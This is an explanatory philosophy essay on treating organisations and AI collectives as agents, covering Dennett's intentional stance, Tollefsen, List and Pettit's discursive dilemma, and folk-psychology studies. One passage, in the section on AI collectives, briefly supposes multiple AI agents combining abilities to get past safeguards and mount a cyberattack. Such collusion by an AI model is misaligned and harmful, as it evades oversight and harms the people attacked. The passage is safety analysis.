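# Interpreting Groups as Agents: The Intentional Stance toward Human Organisations and AI Collectives

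## What is it to treat something as an agent?

Interpretivism about group agency is the view that a group of people, such as a company, a court or a committee, is an agent in its own right when an observer can reliably predict and explain what it does by ascribing beliefs and goals to the group itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this method for people, animals and machines. Deborah Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* (2015) and Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) applied it to organisations. Most of this literature concerns human groups, though some recent writers ask whether systems of many interacting AI agents are also agents in this sense.

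"Agent" is a fairly thin notion here. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports List's definition, on which an agent has states that represent the world as it is (beliefs), states that represent the world as the agent wants it (goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings in light of both. The definition does not mention consciousness or feeling. It also leaves open how anyone could tell that a company, which has no brain of its own, has beliefs or goals.

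### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, approached this question through the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player wants to predict the computer's next move and can do so in three ways.

Someone who knows a chess computer's program can work out its reply to any move by following the instructions step by step. This is the design stance, which means predicting a system by assuming that it will work as designed. It does not require knowing what the machine is made of, and the level of detail can vary. One engineer may treat whole strategy-generators as the smallest parts, while another may go down to transistors and switches. But the design stance applies only when the machine is in working order. Predicting what a flooded or unplugged computer will do requires the physical stance, which means predicting a system from its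 physical make-up and the laws of nature. The physical stance could in principle predict the chess moves too, but in practice there are too many variables for anyone to do so.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 had also become too complex to predict from the design stance, even for the people who wrote them. A player's best hope is to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expect the program to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it is rational and ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

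The intentional stance is a risky way to predict a chess machine's moves. The player assumes that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good. He may misjudge what information the machine has, the position may have no single best move, or the machine may be better at chess than he is. Still, the method often works when no other is manageable, and nobody has to use it permanently. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the programmer who wants to improve the machine takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

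### How an intentional prediction works

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to treat something as an agent. First, we decide to treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have, on the same basis. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires given those beliefs.

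This method depends mostly on the word "ought", and Dennett gives rules for applying it. An interpreter should assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. For example, hardly anyone believes a man who watched a gun being loaded and then claims not to have known it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs, as when a man wrongly believes something because he rightly believes that a clever friend told him so and meant no deceit. The interpreter starts with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to satisfy them. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises that assumption downward as the evidence requires.

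People can predict, without studying mice in mazes, that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese. If the mouse went to the cat instead, they would first suppose that it had not seen the cat. Dennett observes that people revise their view of what a creature knows or wants well before they give up on its rationality. This makes the method flexible, but an interpreter who can always revise the ascribed beliefs afterwards can make them fit any behaviour. The ascription must therefore be tested on behaviour that the interpreter has not yet seen.

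Predictions from the intentional stance are also rather coarse. In a typical chess position, the stance narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It cannot predict a stockbroker's exact trades, but it may make us very confident that he will not buy utilities today. Dennett asks the reader to imagine that the US Secretary of State announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Anyone can foresee that the President will confer with the Cabinet, that the Cabinet, itself a group, will support relieving the Secretary of his duties, and that editorials and letters to the editor will follow, although we could not practicably trace that chain of events using physics.

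### Testing an ascription: the tidying robot

List and Pettit's standard case of a simple agent is a robot that sets fallen objects upright. An observer sees it roll up to a bottle lying on its side and stand the bottle up. She ascribes to it the goal of keeping bottles upright and a belief about where the fallen one is.

One success proves very little, because a machine that swings its arm through the same arc every minute would also succeed if a bottle happened to lie in the right spot. So the observer knocks over a larger bottle, farther away and off to the side, where the swinging arm would miss it. To put this bottle upright, as Pettit points out, the robot has to adjust to its size, shape, distance and direction, and for this it must in some sense register the particulars of each scene. If the robot keeps succeeding, the observer can predict its movements in layouts she has never tried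 by attributing to it one goal and a few beliefs about location.

The same test applies to organisations. In Tollefsen's example, an observer can predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in gas prices while ignoring what individual managers do. The observer changes the circumstances, or waits for them to change, and checks whether the company's behaviour changes in the way that would serve the goal she has ascribed to it.

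Robots of this kind set a low bar for agency. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that many AI systems seem to readily meet List and Pettit's definition, since engineers already describe reinforcement learning (the training of a system by reward) in terms of states, actions and environments. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore implies nothing about how clever it is or what anyone owes it.

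### From a useful method to a theory of belief

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one can predict the chess computer by ascribing beliefs to it. He declined to say that it really has them, and he did not mind if others preferred to speak of information stores and goal specifications. Ten years later he went further and wrote that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to being one.

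Interpretivism is that stronger claim, and for groups and individuals alike it comes to this principle:

> An entity has beliefs and goals if and only if an idealised interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing those beliefs and goals to it from the intentional stance.

The idealised interpreter is an imagined observer who knows all the behavioural facts about the entity and can process them. The observer is idealised because real observers miss things, and whether a company has goals should not depend on how perceptive its analysts are. The idealisation also answers the objection that interpretivism makes belief depend on who is interpreting. Dennett says that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. To succeed, the stance must do more than fit what the interpreter already knew, because otherwise a lectern would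 count as an agent that wants to stay where it is.

The main rival is functionalism, here the view that having beliefs and goals requires internal states with the right causal roles. To decide whether the robot has a goal, a functionalist considers the calculations in its processor, while an interpretivist needs only its movements. Both can accept group agents. For the functionalist, a company believes that a market is profitable if some state inside the company responds to evidence about the market and, together with the company's other states, leads it to enter. For the interpretivist, the company has this belief if the belief is part of the ascription that best predicts what the company does. List and Pettit are hard to place because they use Dennett's intentional stance but also describe their account of mind as functionalist. Some commentators class them with Tollefsen as interpretivists,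 whereas *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites Tollefsen for the interpretivist defence of group agency and List and Pettit for the functionalist one.

### Real patterns

Perhaps observers talk of beliefs only because they are too slow to predict behaviour from physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett with a story about Martians intelligent enough to predict every human movement from the motion of particles. Would humans have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

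Dennett replied that such Martians would miss a real regularity in the world. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) made the idea of such a regularity precise. A picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety, can always be transmitted by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If each row consists of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, a single sentence is enough. If a few dots break the pattern, the sender can add a list of exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so twenty exceptions add about 200 bits, and the description is still far shorter than the full list. At about ninety exceptions, listing them this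 way no longer saves anything, though a more efficient code can do better. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the grid's entire physics, yet shapes called gliders travel across it, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer of some ten trillion cells from gliders and other shapes. Suppose that this computer plays chess against itself. An observer could predict what happens next by computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or she could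 recognise the computer as a chess player, work out White's best move, and translate that move back into cells. The second method takes far less computation, but it is riskier because the chess program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and wreck the machine.

Dennett illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity with two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many misses. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he misses less often but works much harder for each bet. Both can get rich, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. An observer of a large organisation faces much the same choice. She can follow thousands of employees, or she can ascribe a few goals to the organisation and accept some mistakes.

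### Group agents and aggregates

Not every group that people describe as wanting something is an agent. "The company wants to leave the German market" and "the bond market wants lower deficits" have the same grammar, but List and Pettit treat talk of what "the market" demands as metaphorical shorthand for a pattern in what many separate people believe and do. Traders buy and sell for their own reasons, and their trades set the price. A collection like this, whose members interact without forming an agent, is an aggregate. A group agent has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them. For example, the company adopts a plan to leave Germany, and when one buyer for its German business withdraws, it looks for another.

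In an even simpler example from John Searle, people in a park all run for the same shelter when rain threatens. "They wanted to stay dry" is true only because each person wanted to stay dry.

Some philosophers think that groups are agents only metaphorically. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* reports the objection that collections of people have beliefs and intentions only in an "as-if" sense, either by analogy with human minds or because somebody, usually the law, has declared that they count as having them. Dennett's followers reject the distinction in that form. Dennett thought that any attempt to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely useful to treat as if they did would either never end or be settled by decree. But interpretivists still need a way to distinguish the company from the bond market, and predictability alone seems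 too weak a test, since economists can sometimes predict markets too.

### Kinds of AI collective

An AI collective is any system of several interacting AI agents, whether or not the system is itself an agent. These systems differ considerably in how their agents are connected.

In an ensemble, several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same question, and a fixed rule combines their outputs into one. For example, five copies might each read a scan, with the majority verdict taken as the answer. An orchestrator is an AI agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. If asked for a market survey, it might send one worker to collect prices and another to read company reports, then write the survey from their findings. An agent swarm consists of many agents working in parallel with little or no central direction, each responding to its own task and to whatever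 the others have left in a shared workspace. An orchestrator and its workers look a little like a firm with a manager, and a swarm looks a little like a market, but these resemblances don't determine what should be interpreted as an agent. The workers may be only tools of the orchestrator, which would then be the only agent worth interpreting, and a swarm may turn out to pursue one goal steadily, as a single agent would.

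*Can AI systems have free will?*, which draws on List's work, treats group agents and AI systems as two examples of a similar phenomenon, with different "hardware": social for groups and electronic for AI systems. The question in each case is whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour presents it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. Economists already explain firms in roughly this way when they model them as rational maximisers of profit.

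That argument compares a company with an AI system. An AI collective combines electronic parts with something like a social organisation, so we can ask whether to treat its members as agents and whether to treat the whole as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to view a group of agents as a single agent. The paper treats this as a safety problem because several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone.

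Two of the dangers it mentions show how much the cases can differ. Competing agents, each acting rationally, may rapidly use up a resource that they share. The members' own goals explain this outcome, so saying that the group "wanted" to exhaust the resource would add nothing. Agents might also combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. The attack is a better candidate for a goal of the whole group, but one person giving orders to all the agents could produce the same attack. An observer would have to test the group as she tested the robot, by blocking one route, removing a member, and watching whether the rest still work towards the same end.

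## What gives a group a point of view of its own?

According to Tollefsen, a company has beliefs and goals and the bond market does not because only the company has a rational point of view, the standpoint from which we assess an agent's beliefs, goals and acts for consistency and truth. We can ask whether a carmaker's prices make sense given what it believes about its customers. It is much harder to ask this about the bond market, because its traders hold conflicting beliefs and nobody is trying to reconcile them. A company is also usually easier to predict than the bond market, but this is a difference of degree and does not explain why only the company should have beliefs and goals.

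### Tollefsen's argument

Katherine Ritchie, in a 2016 review of *Groups as Agents*, sets out how Tollefsen gets from interpreting people to interpreting groups. When we interpret a person, we follow Dennett's method and also assume that she has a rational point of view. Tollefsen holds that interpreting groups is "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals" and follows the same rules. Her argument then has a simple form:

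> If we can reliably interpret a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, the system is an agent. We can reliably interpret the behaviour of some groups in this way. Therefore, some groups are agents.

Tollefsen's argument starts from interpretivism. As Ritchie notes, the book does not argue for this premise, and Tollefsen says so openly. A reader who holds another theory of mind can therefore reject the argument before it reaches groups. The claim about groups is limited to organisations that have ways of making decisions and that survive changes of membership, such as firms, governments and universities, so it excludes two friends deciding what to cook for dinner.

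Many people first object that a company has no brain. Bij de Weg (2021), in *Collective intentionality and the constitution view*, summarises Tollefsen's reply. Thinking takes place in the brain, but we ascribe an intention to the whole person, and we work out what she intends from her actions and situation without examining her brain. We can do the same with a company. Bij de Weg considers this a useful method that avoids the question of what a group's intentions are. But Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, describes the book's interpretivism as a theory of what mental states are, namely dispositions of a whole system. On this theory, a carmaker's belief that large cars will sell badly consists in how the whole company tends to behave, for example by cutting production and offering discounts.

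### The Navy and Ford

*Organizations as true believers* (Tollefsen, 2002) supports the claim about groups with two examples. In one, an observer wants to explain why the Navy fired on other ships during a blockade. She reads the Navy's published rules of engagement, under which it will, in certain conditions, fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. She can then explain the gunfire by saying that the Navy believed a ship had hostile intent and acted on its rules, without knowing which officer gave the order or how he felt about it.

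The published rules serve as the rational point of view here. They determine what counts as a reason for the Navy to fire and give anyone a standard for criticising it. If the Navy fires on a ship it believes is harmless, it has broken its own rules, whatever the officers involved wanted.

In the Ford example, the company's aims play this part. Suppose gas prices rise. The observer assumes that Ford wants to maximise profits and avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and that it believes people are less likely to buy them when gas is expensive. A rational company with these beliefs and goals would discount its large vehicles, so she predicts that Ford will.

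Neither example is a very demanding test. In the Navy case, the observer explains something that has already happened, but cannot adjust the rules to fit the gunfire because the Navy published them beforehand. The Ford case is a real prediction, but it relies on an aim that nearly every carmaker shares, so its success would reveal little about Ford. A harder test would be to start from something peculiar to one company, such as a long-standing commitment to a loss-making market, and correctly predict that the company will stay when its competitors leave. Some critics would add that the observer is really predicting the behaviour of Ford's executives.

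A group's published position can also be a poor guide to what it believes. Tollefsen mentions the tobacco company Brown and Williamson, whose internal documents reached a researcher in 1994. Researchers who studied them concluded that the company had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes are addictive, and had consistently denied it in public. An interpreter who trusted the denials could not explain why the company hid adverse scientific evidence, but she could if she ascribed to it the belief recorded in its documents and the goal of protecting its business. Rules and statements are therefore evidence of a group's point of view only to the extent that the group acts on them.

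### Deliberating for the organisation

Dennett's intentional stance works even on a mouse deciding whether to move toward a cat or a piece of cheese. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, came to interpretivism by asking how we could understand a stranger's speech. He argued that we can understand it only if we assume that most of what the stranger believes is true and consistent. Both philosophers treat rationality mainly as something the interpreter has to assume.

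Tollefsen's dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), builds on both but requires more. For Tollefsen, a rational point of view is also the standpoint from which an agent deliberates and a "locus of authority and responsibility". In a company, for example, a sales manager may privately think that a car is overpriced, but it takes a decision made through the company's own procedures to change the price, and the company has to answer for the result.

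Only a group's members can do its deliberating. Tollefsen's solution, quoted by Moen (2019) in *Redundant Group Agency*, is that people who deliberate in an organisation adopt its point of view and set aside their own. For example, a doctor on a hospital's purchasing committee might want to work with the newest scanner, but on the committee she has to ask what the hospital has reason to buy, given its budget and patients. If she argues from her own preferences, her colleagues can object that she is answering the wrong question. When she retires, her successor can take up the same question with the same budget and records, which helps to explain how the hospital can keep its goals while its staff changes.

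Two groups with the same members can have different points of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Collective Intentionality* gives an example, similar to one by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which a company's Dress Code committee and its Phone committee have the same members. Every member thinks that spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. It seems right to say that the Dress Code committee believes this, but the Phone committee seems to have no view about spandex.

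Gilbert uses such cases to argue against the view that a group's belief is just a belief that most of its members hold. Some distrust the cases because they appeal to our sense of what it would be natural to say, and the Encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Angelo Corlett has criticised them. An interpretivist can also support the verdict on the two committees by appealing to prediction. If we ascribe the belief to the Dress Code committee, we can predict that it will propose a rule against spandex, whereas ascribing it to the Phone committee doesn't help us predict anything that committee will do.

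### Does a group know what its members know?

If a group has its own point of view, information in a member's head does not automatically belong to the group. Tollefsen quotes the 9/11 Commission's finding that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". The bureau had no effective way of collecting and sharing what its staff had learned.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a court took a different approach and credited a bank with everything its employees knew and whatever followed from that knowledge. As Tollefsen recounts the case, the law required banks to report cash transfers of more than $10,000. Three tellers cashed separate checks for one customer, each below the limit but together above it. Their supervisor knew the law but not the transactions. The court therefore found that the bank had knowingly broken the law, although the employees were innocent because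 none of them knew both the law and the facts.

Dennett's rule was to ascribe to a system the relevant truths that its experience has made available to it. But what was available to a teller was not necessarily available to the bank. The court's ascription also does poorly as a prediction, because an observer who ascribed the knowledge to the bank, along with a wish to obey the law, would have expected it to file a report, and it did not. Tollefsen thinks that the court was holding the bank to a standard, not detecting a mental state that already existed. The standard changed how banks behave. Most now use software that tracks deposits and identifies those that would break the rule, so an observer can now reasonably expect a bank to notice a customer like this one.

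From cases like this, Tollefsen concludes that people make institutions more like agents by treating them as agents. An institution that must answer for its beliefs and goals sets up procedures for keeping them in order, which makes it easier to interpret. This 2025 argument is more cautious than her earlier one. *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (Tollefsen 2002) argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents, whereas the 2025 argument can stay neutral on whether groups have minds, since treating them as agents may only regulate individuals. For an interpretivist, though, it shouldn't matter much that outsiders helped to produce the pattern. Parents also teach children to do what they said they would do, and we still think the children have intentions.

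### Rovane's account: a commitment to unity

Tollefsen starts with our practice of interpreting others and asks what we assume about them when we do this, whereas the philosopher Carol Rovane starts with deliberation. In her view, an agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that fall under a single commitment to rational unity. Such an agent tries to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what they imply, rank its options consistently and do what is best, all things considered. Its point of view includes whatever falls under "all things", so the commitment settles which thoughts and actions belong to which agent.

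Rovane thinks nobody is born with this commitment. Small children act on whatever they want at the moment, and people become unified agents through effort, because they take up projects that require unity. A project such as a career may require unity across a whole life, but other projects require it only within part of a life, or across several lives. A group of people can therefore form one agent in the same way a single person does, and a single person can contain more than one agent.

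Rovane's example is a philosophy department designing its PhD programme. If its members only argued and voted, and a student asked why she had to take a certain course, they could only tell her that the vote went that way. A more responsible department would gather every relevant consideration its members have raised and work out what these considerations support when taken together. It could then give the student reasons, although these might not match any one professor's reasoning. Rovane does not think it matters that the professors have to talk to each other to do this, while a person can deliberate silently. She claims only that such groups are possible, though she thinks some existing groups may qualify.

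On Rovane's account, if a professor's thoughts about the programme belong to the department's point of view, what remains is the point of view of an agent somewhat smaller than a whole human being. On Tollefsen's account, by contrast, a person could deliberate for the department in the morning and for herself in the afternoon while remaining one agent. Rovane's account also leaves unclear who decides whether to miss a department meeting for a child's birthday. It seems that the whole person must weigh the two. Rovane could reply that a person can do so only if she has committed to unity across both parts of her life, and that some people have not.

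Rovane also gives prediction a smaller role. On her view, an agent can have a commitment and often fail to live up to it, so long as it treats its failures as grounds for self-criticism, so a commitment is not a disposition to behave in a certain way. A department that kept contradicting itself could still be an agent if it regarded the contradictions as faults. An interpretivist would have to say that, beyond some point, such a department could not be interpreted at all. In practice, the two views will often agree, because self-criticism tends to have visible effects. If a student points out that two requirements conflict, we can see whether the department changes one of them.

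### Three standards of rationality

List and Pettit say in more detail what a system must do for us to interpret it. They describe three kinds of standards, which Moen summarises, and each kind supports a different step in Dennett's method of prediction.

Attitude-to-fact standards require an agent to ensure, as far as possible, that its beliefs about the world are true. A carmaker that still believes gas is cheap a year after the price has doubled falls short of these standards. Without them, an observer could not work out what the company believes from its circumstances.

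Attitude-to-attitude standards require an agent's beliefs and goals to be consistent with one another. If a company believes both that buyers want large cars and that they do not, an observer has as much reason to expect it to increase production as to cut it.

Attitude-to-action standards require an agent to act on its beliefs and goals. For a group to meet them, some members must be able to act on its behalf. If a company decides to offer a discount but no dealer lowers a price, an observer who correctly identified the decision may still wrongly predict the company's behaviour.

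No agent meets these standards perfectly. List and Pettit's best-known argument shows that a group may fail to meet even the standard of consistency, though each of its members is consistent and votes honestly.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a carmaker has a three-person committee, A, B and C, decide on its discounts. They consider whether gas will stay expensive (p) and whether a discount would clear the unsold large cars (q), and they have agreed to offer the discount only if both are true. A accepts both claims, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q.

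| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Premise-based procedure | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Conclusion-based procedure | unsettled | unsettled | rejects |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q", a contradiction known as the discursive dilemma. Three people can combine their consistent views on p and q in 64 ways, and six of these produce the contradiction. All six are the pattern in the table with the members in different orders. The problem is fairly uncommon in a committee of three whose members are equally likely to hold any consistent view, but no committee that votes on each claim separately can rule it out.

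The committee can restore consistency with a premise-based procedure, in which the members vote only on p and q and the committee accepts whatever follows from the results. It then accepts "p and q" and offers the discount, although two of its three members, B and C, think the conditions for a discount have not been met.

With a conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes on "p and q" and rejects it. To be consistent, it must also reject p or q, and the procedure does not determine which. Whichever it rejects, it will again hold a view that two of its three members do not share. It could instead leave both questions open, but then its decision would have no settled beliefs to support it. Moen therefore thinks the premise-based procedure gives a better basis for the idea of group agency. A committee that uses it can also say why it acted, as Rovane's department can.

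List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002. When propositions are connected as they are here, no voting rule can work for every combination of consistent views among the members, count all members equally, treat every proposition in the same way, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. The premise-based procedure avoids the problem because it treats propositions differently. Members vote on the premises, and the group derives the conclusion from the results.

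We therefore cannot always work out a group's view on a question by counting its members' views on it. Suppose a second committee also uses the premise-based procedure, and one of its members accepts both p and q while the other two reject both. In each committee, one member accepts the conclusion, "p and q", and two reject it. Yet the original committee accepts the conclusion and the second rejects it.

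List and Pettit take this to show that a group can have a mind of its own. On their view, a group run by a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are simply the dictator's, and a group that always follows its majority lacks independent attitudes for a similar reason. But the dilemma doesn't prove that much, because anyone who knows how the members voted on p and q, and which procedure the committee uses, can calculate its conclusion without treating it as an agent. A spreadsheet could also apply the premise-based procedure. The result concerns only consistency, so it doesn't establish that the committee's beliefs are true. Moen also argues that members may vote dishonestly on one question to get their way on another.

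Pettit prefers a less mechanical solution, in which the members take a trial vote, see that their majority views conflict, and discuss which to give up. They might accept the discount, or re-examine the gas forecasts and reject p. Tollefsen's idea of taking up the organisation's point of view is useful here. B still doubts that a discount would work, but he now has to ask what the committee should conclude, given everything else it has accepted. An observer can't use a fixed rule to work out the outcome from the trial vote, so she has to ask which solution best fits the committee's aims and past decisions. She could also study the members. Corver (2025) argues in *Explaining collective agency* that their beliefs and goals should be her main evidence.

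The conflict can also develop slowly. Suppose the committee accepts p in March, with votes from A and B, and q in June, with votes from A and C. In September it has to decide on the discount, which B and C both oppose. An observer who goes by the committee's record will predict a discount, while one who counts opinions in September will predict no discount. Which of them is right depends on whether B and C treat the earlier judgements as binding.

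## Do people mean it when they ascribe beliefs to groups?

Tollefsen calls the interpretation of groups an extension of how we make sense of individuals. This is partly a claim about ordinary practice, which researchers can test. People certainly talk this way. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) collects news reports of what Apple thinks, wants and intends. But a journalist who writes that Apple wants its customers' old phones may only be talking about Apple's managers. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that corporations have no beliefs, thoughts or desires in his 2010 dissent in *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court case on companies' political spending, but he could presumably still read a headline about what Apple wanted without thinking it false.

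### Literal and summative readings

On the literal reading, "the company believes that sales will fall" ascribes a belief to the company itself. On the summative reading, which the philosopher Anthony Quinton defended in 1975, the sentence is an indirect way of saying that all or most of the company's members believe it. In Quinton's example, someone who says that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that most industrial workers are. This reading seems right for the working class, which has no procedure for deciding as a group, but it is harder to defend for organisations, which usually have one.

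One of Gilbert's objections to the summative reading is the case of a philosophy department whose members all privately think that eating meat is immoral but are afraid to say so. It would be odd to say that the department believes this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a more complex summative account can handle this case by requiring the members to know that most of them share the belief. But that account cannot handle a case in which politicians vote for an abortion ban under pressure from their constituents, though none of them personally supports it. We would probably still say that the group believes in the ban.

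These are philosophers' verdicts on their own examples. The two readings also imply different things about what other people will say. If ascriptions to groups are only shorthand for ascriptions to members, we would not expect people to ascribe an attitude to a group while denying that any member has it.

### When a group and its members differ

Jenkins and colleagues tested this prediction on 116 Yale students and faculty, who each read eight short stories. In four, all the members had an attitude that the group might lack. For example, the members of an organisation that opposes the death penalty are also interested in American history, so they start a historical society with exactly the same members. Does the historical society want to fight the death penalty? In the other four, the group might have an attitude that no member had. In one, some members of a community association want to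 play punk at an event and can't stand classical music, others want classical and can't stand punk, and the association settles on classic rock. Does the association prefer classic rock?

Each participant answered questions about either the group, any of its members, or each of its members, on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). In stories like the one about the historical society, participants were less willing to ascribe the attitude to the group than to its members. In stories like the one about classic rock, they were more willing to ascribe it to the group, and their average answer about the group was above the midpoint.

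The results favour the literal reading over Quinton's, but they are weaker evidence against more complicated kinds of shorthand. "The association prefers classic rock" might mean only that its members chose it as a compromise. In another story, an organisation builds a space shuttle although nobody in it works on every part, and "the organisation knows how to build a shuttle" might mean that its members know how between them. Jenkins and colleagues conclude from this experiment only that people can ascribe "a property of some sort" to the group.

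Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, asked people about a group's intentions. Some participants read a story in which researchers tell a company's board that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The board replies that it cares only about profit and goes ahead. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". All 65 participants rated how far they agreed that the board had affected the environment intentionally, on a scale from 0 to 8. The average was 7.48 for harm and 1.29 for help. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had found the same asymmetry for individuals in 2003.

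The participants might have been thinking of the individual directors. Michael and Szigeti therefore gave 102 new people a revised story in which every director personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed. The averages were now 6.94 for harm and 3.81 for help, and about three-quarters of those who read the harm version agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. This is hard to explain on the summative reading, although some readers may have blamed the directors for giving in.

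The asymmetry also complicates any appeal to ordinary practice. In both versions the board knows what the programme will do and cares only about profit, so an observer would predict the same decision. People describe the two decisions differently because one has a bad side effect. They therefore ascribe intentions to groups partly on the basis of moral judgement, and not only to predict what the groups will do. They do the same with individuals.

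### Do people think about companies as they think about individuals?

Someone might ascribe a belief to the company itself but mean something different by "belief" than they would for a person. Jenkins and colleagues used brain imaging to look for this difference. Earlier studies had linked thinking about other people's minds to brain regions including the medial prefrontal cortex, the right temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus. The right temporo-parietal junction seems to respond particularly to beliefs, as opposed to a person's preferences or appearance.

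Nineteen people each read 180 short statements in a brain scanner. In one version of a statement, a man named George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down. In another, United Food Corp. was sure of it, and in a third, statistics showed it. Each participant saw only one version of any statement. The researchers used a separate task about individuals' beliefs to locate the three brain regions in each participant. All three regions were more active for the versions about a person or a company than for those about statistics, and the researchers found no significant difference between person and company.

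The participants also made predictions, such as whether Hailwood, or United Food, would recall asparagus that might be contaminated or cover up the problem. This is close to using the intentional stance, because the questions were about behaviour and contained no words for mental states. Again, there was no significant difference between individuals and companies. But the task included no non-mental predictions for comparison. Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction was also about the same as at rest in both conditions, so the similarity there may only mean that neither kind of prediction engaged the region much.

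The study had only nineteen participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Jenkins and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have been thinking about the company's individual members, which would activate the same regions. The scans fit the literal reading but are weaker evidence for it than the stories about the historical society and the community association.

### Beliefs without feelings

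*How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, describes an experiment by Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) on which mental states people will ascribe to a company. Participants rated ten sentences about the invented Acme Corp. from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The five sentences about states such as believing, wanting and intending had average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6. The five about feelings or experiences, such as great joy and excruciating pain, had averages from 2.1 to 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will ascribe beliefs and goals to a company but not conscious experience.

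Sytsma and Machery gave the same sentences to 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh and found a similar gap, with averages of 5.6 to 6.5 for the first five sentences and 1.6 to 4.0 for the others. But they doubt the explanation. People may refuse to call a company joyful because it cannot smile, laugh or do the other things joyful people do. Another 22 people rated sentences about behaviour and distinguished just as sharply between what companies do and what only individuals do. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7, and a sentence in which Acme eats a burrito averaged 1.2. The first set of ratings also supports their alternative, since the experience people found most natural for Acme was a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, which a company could act on.

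The low ratings are more informative than the high ones, because a sentence can sound natural without being taken literally, as "the market is nervous" does. If sentences about Acme were shorthand for sentences about its employees, as the summative reading holds, "Acme is experiencing great joy" should sound natural too, at least after a good year, since employees can feel joy. Yet people rate it low. A defender of the summative reading could say that people use the shorthand for beliefs and not for feelings, but would then have to explain why.

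The divide fits interpretivism, since an agent in List's sense needs no feelings. But its size varies between cultures. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) found that people in both the United States and Hong Kong were less willing to ascribe conscious states to groups than to individuals, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. Philosophers who appeal to what "we" ordinarily say about groups therefore have to specify whose usage they mean.

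### One mind or many?

The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young (2012) asked whether people who see a mind in a group see less of one in its members. In their first study, 24 people rated 20 groups, including blondes, Facebook users, McDonald's and the US Marine Corps, on how much each group had a mind of its own and how much its average member did. The more mind people saw in a group, the less they saw in its members, with a correlation of −0.60 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). In a second study, in which 18 people rated 20 other groups, the correlation was −0.71.

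Cohesion seems to lead people to ascribe more mind to a group and less to its members. In a third study, 62 people read about student clubs, and the researchers described the same club as close-knit to some participants and as scattered to others. On a seven-point scale, close-knit clubs averaged 4.48 for group mind and scattered ones 3.15. Members averaged 5.43 for individual mind in close-knit clubs and 6.05 in scattered ones.

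This trade-off fits both the literal and the summative reading. It might look like strong evidence for the literal one, because the two ratings should rise together if a group's mind were just the sum of its members' minds. But in everyday English, having "a mind of one's own" means being independent. Participants who gave Marines a low rating may have meant that Marines follow orders and think alike, and the summative shorthand works best for such a group. People also still saw minds in the members, who received higher ratings than the club even when the club was close-knit.

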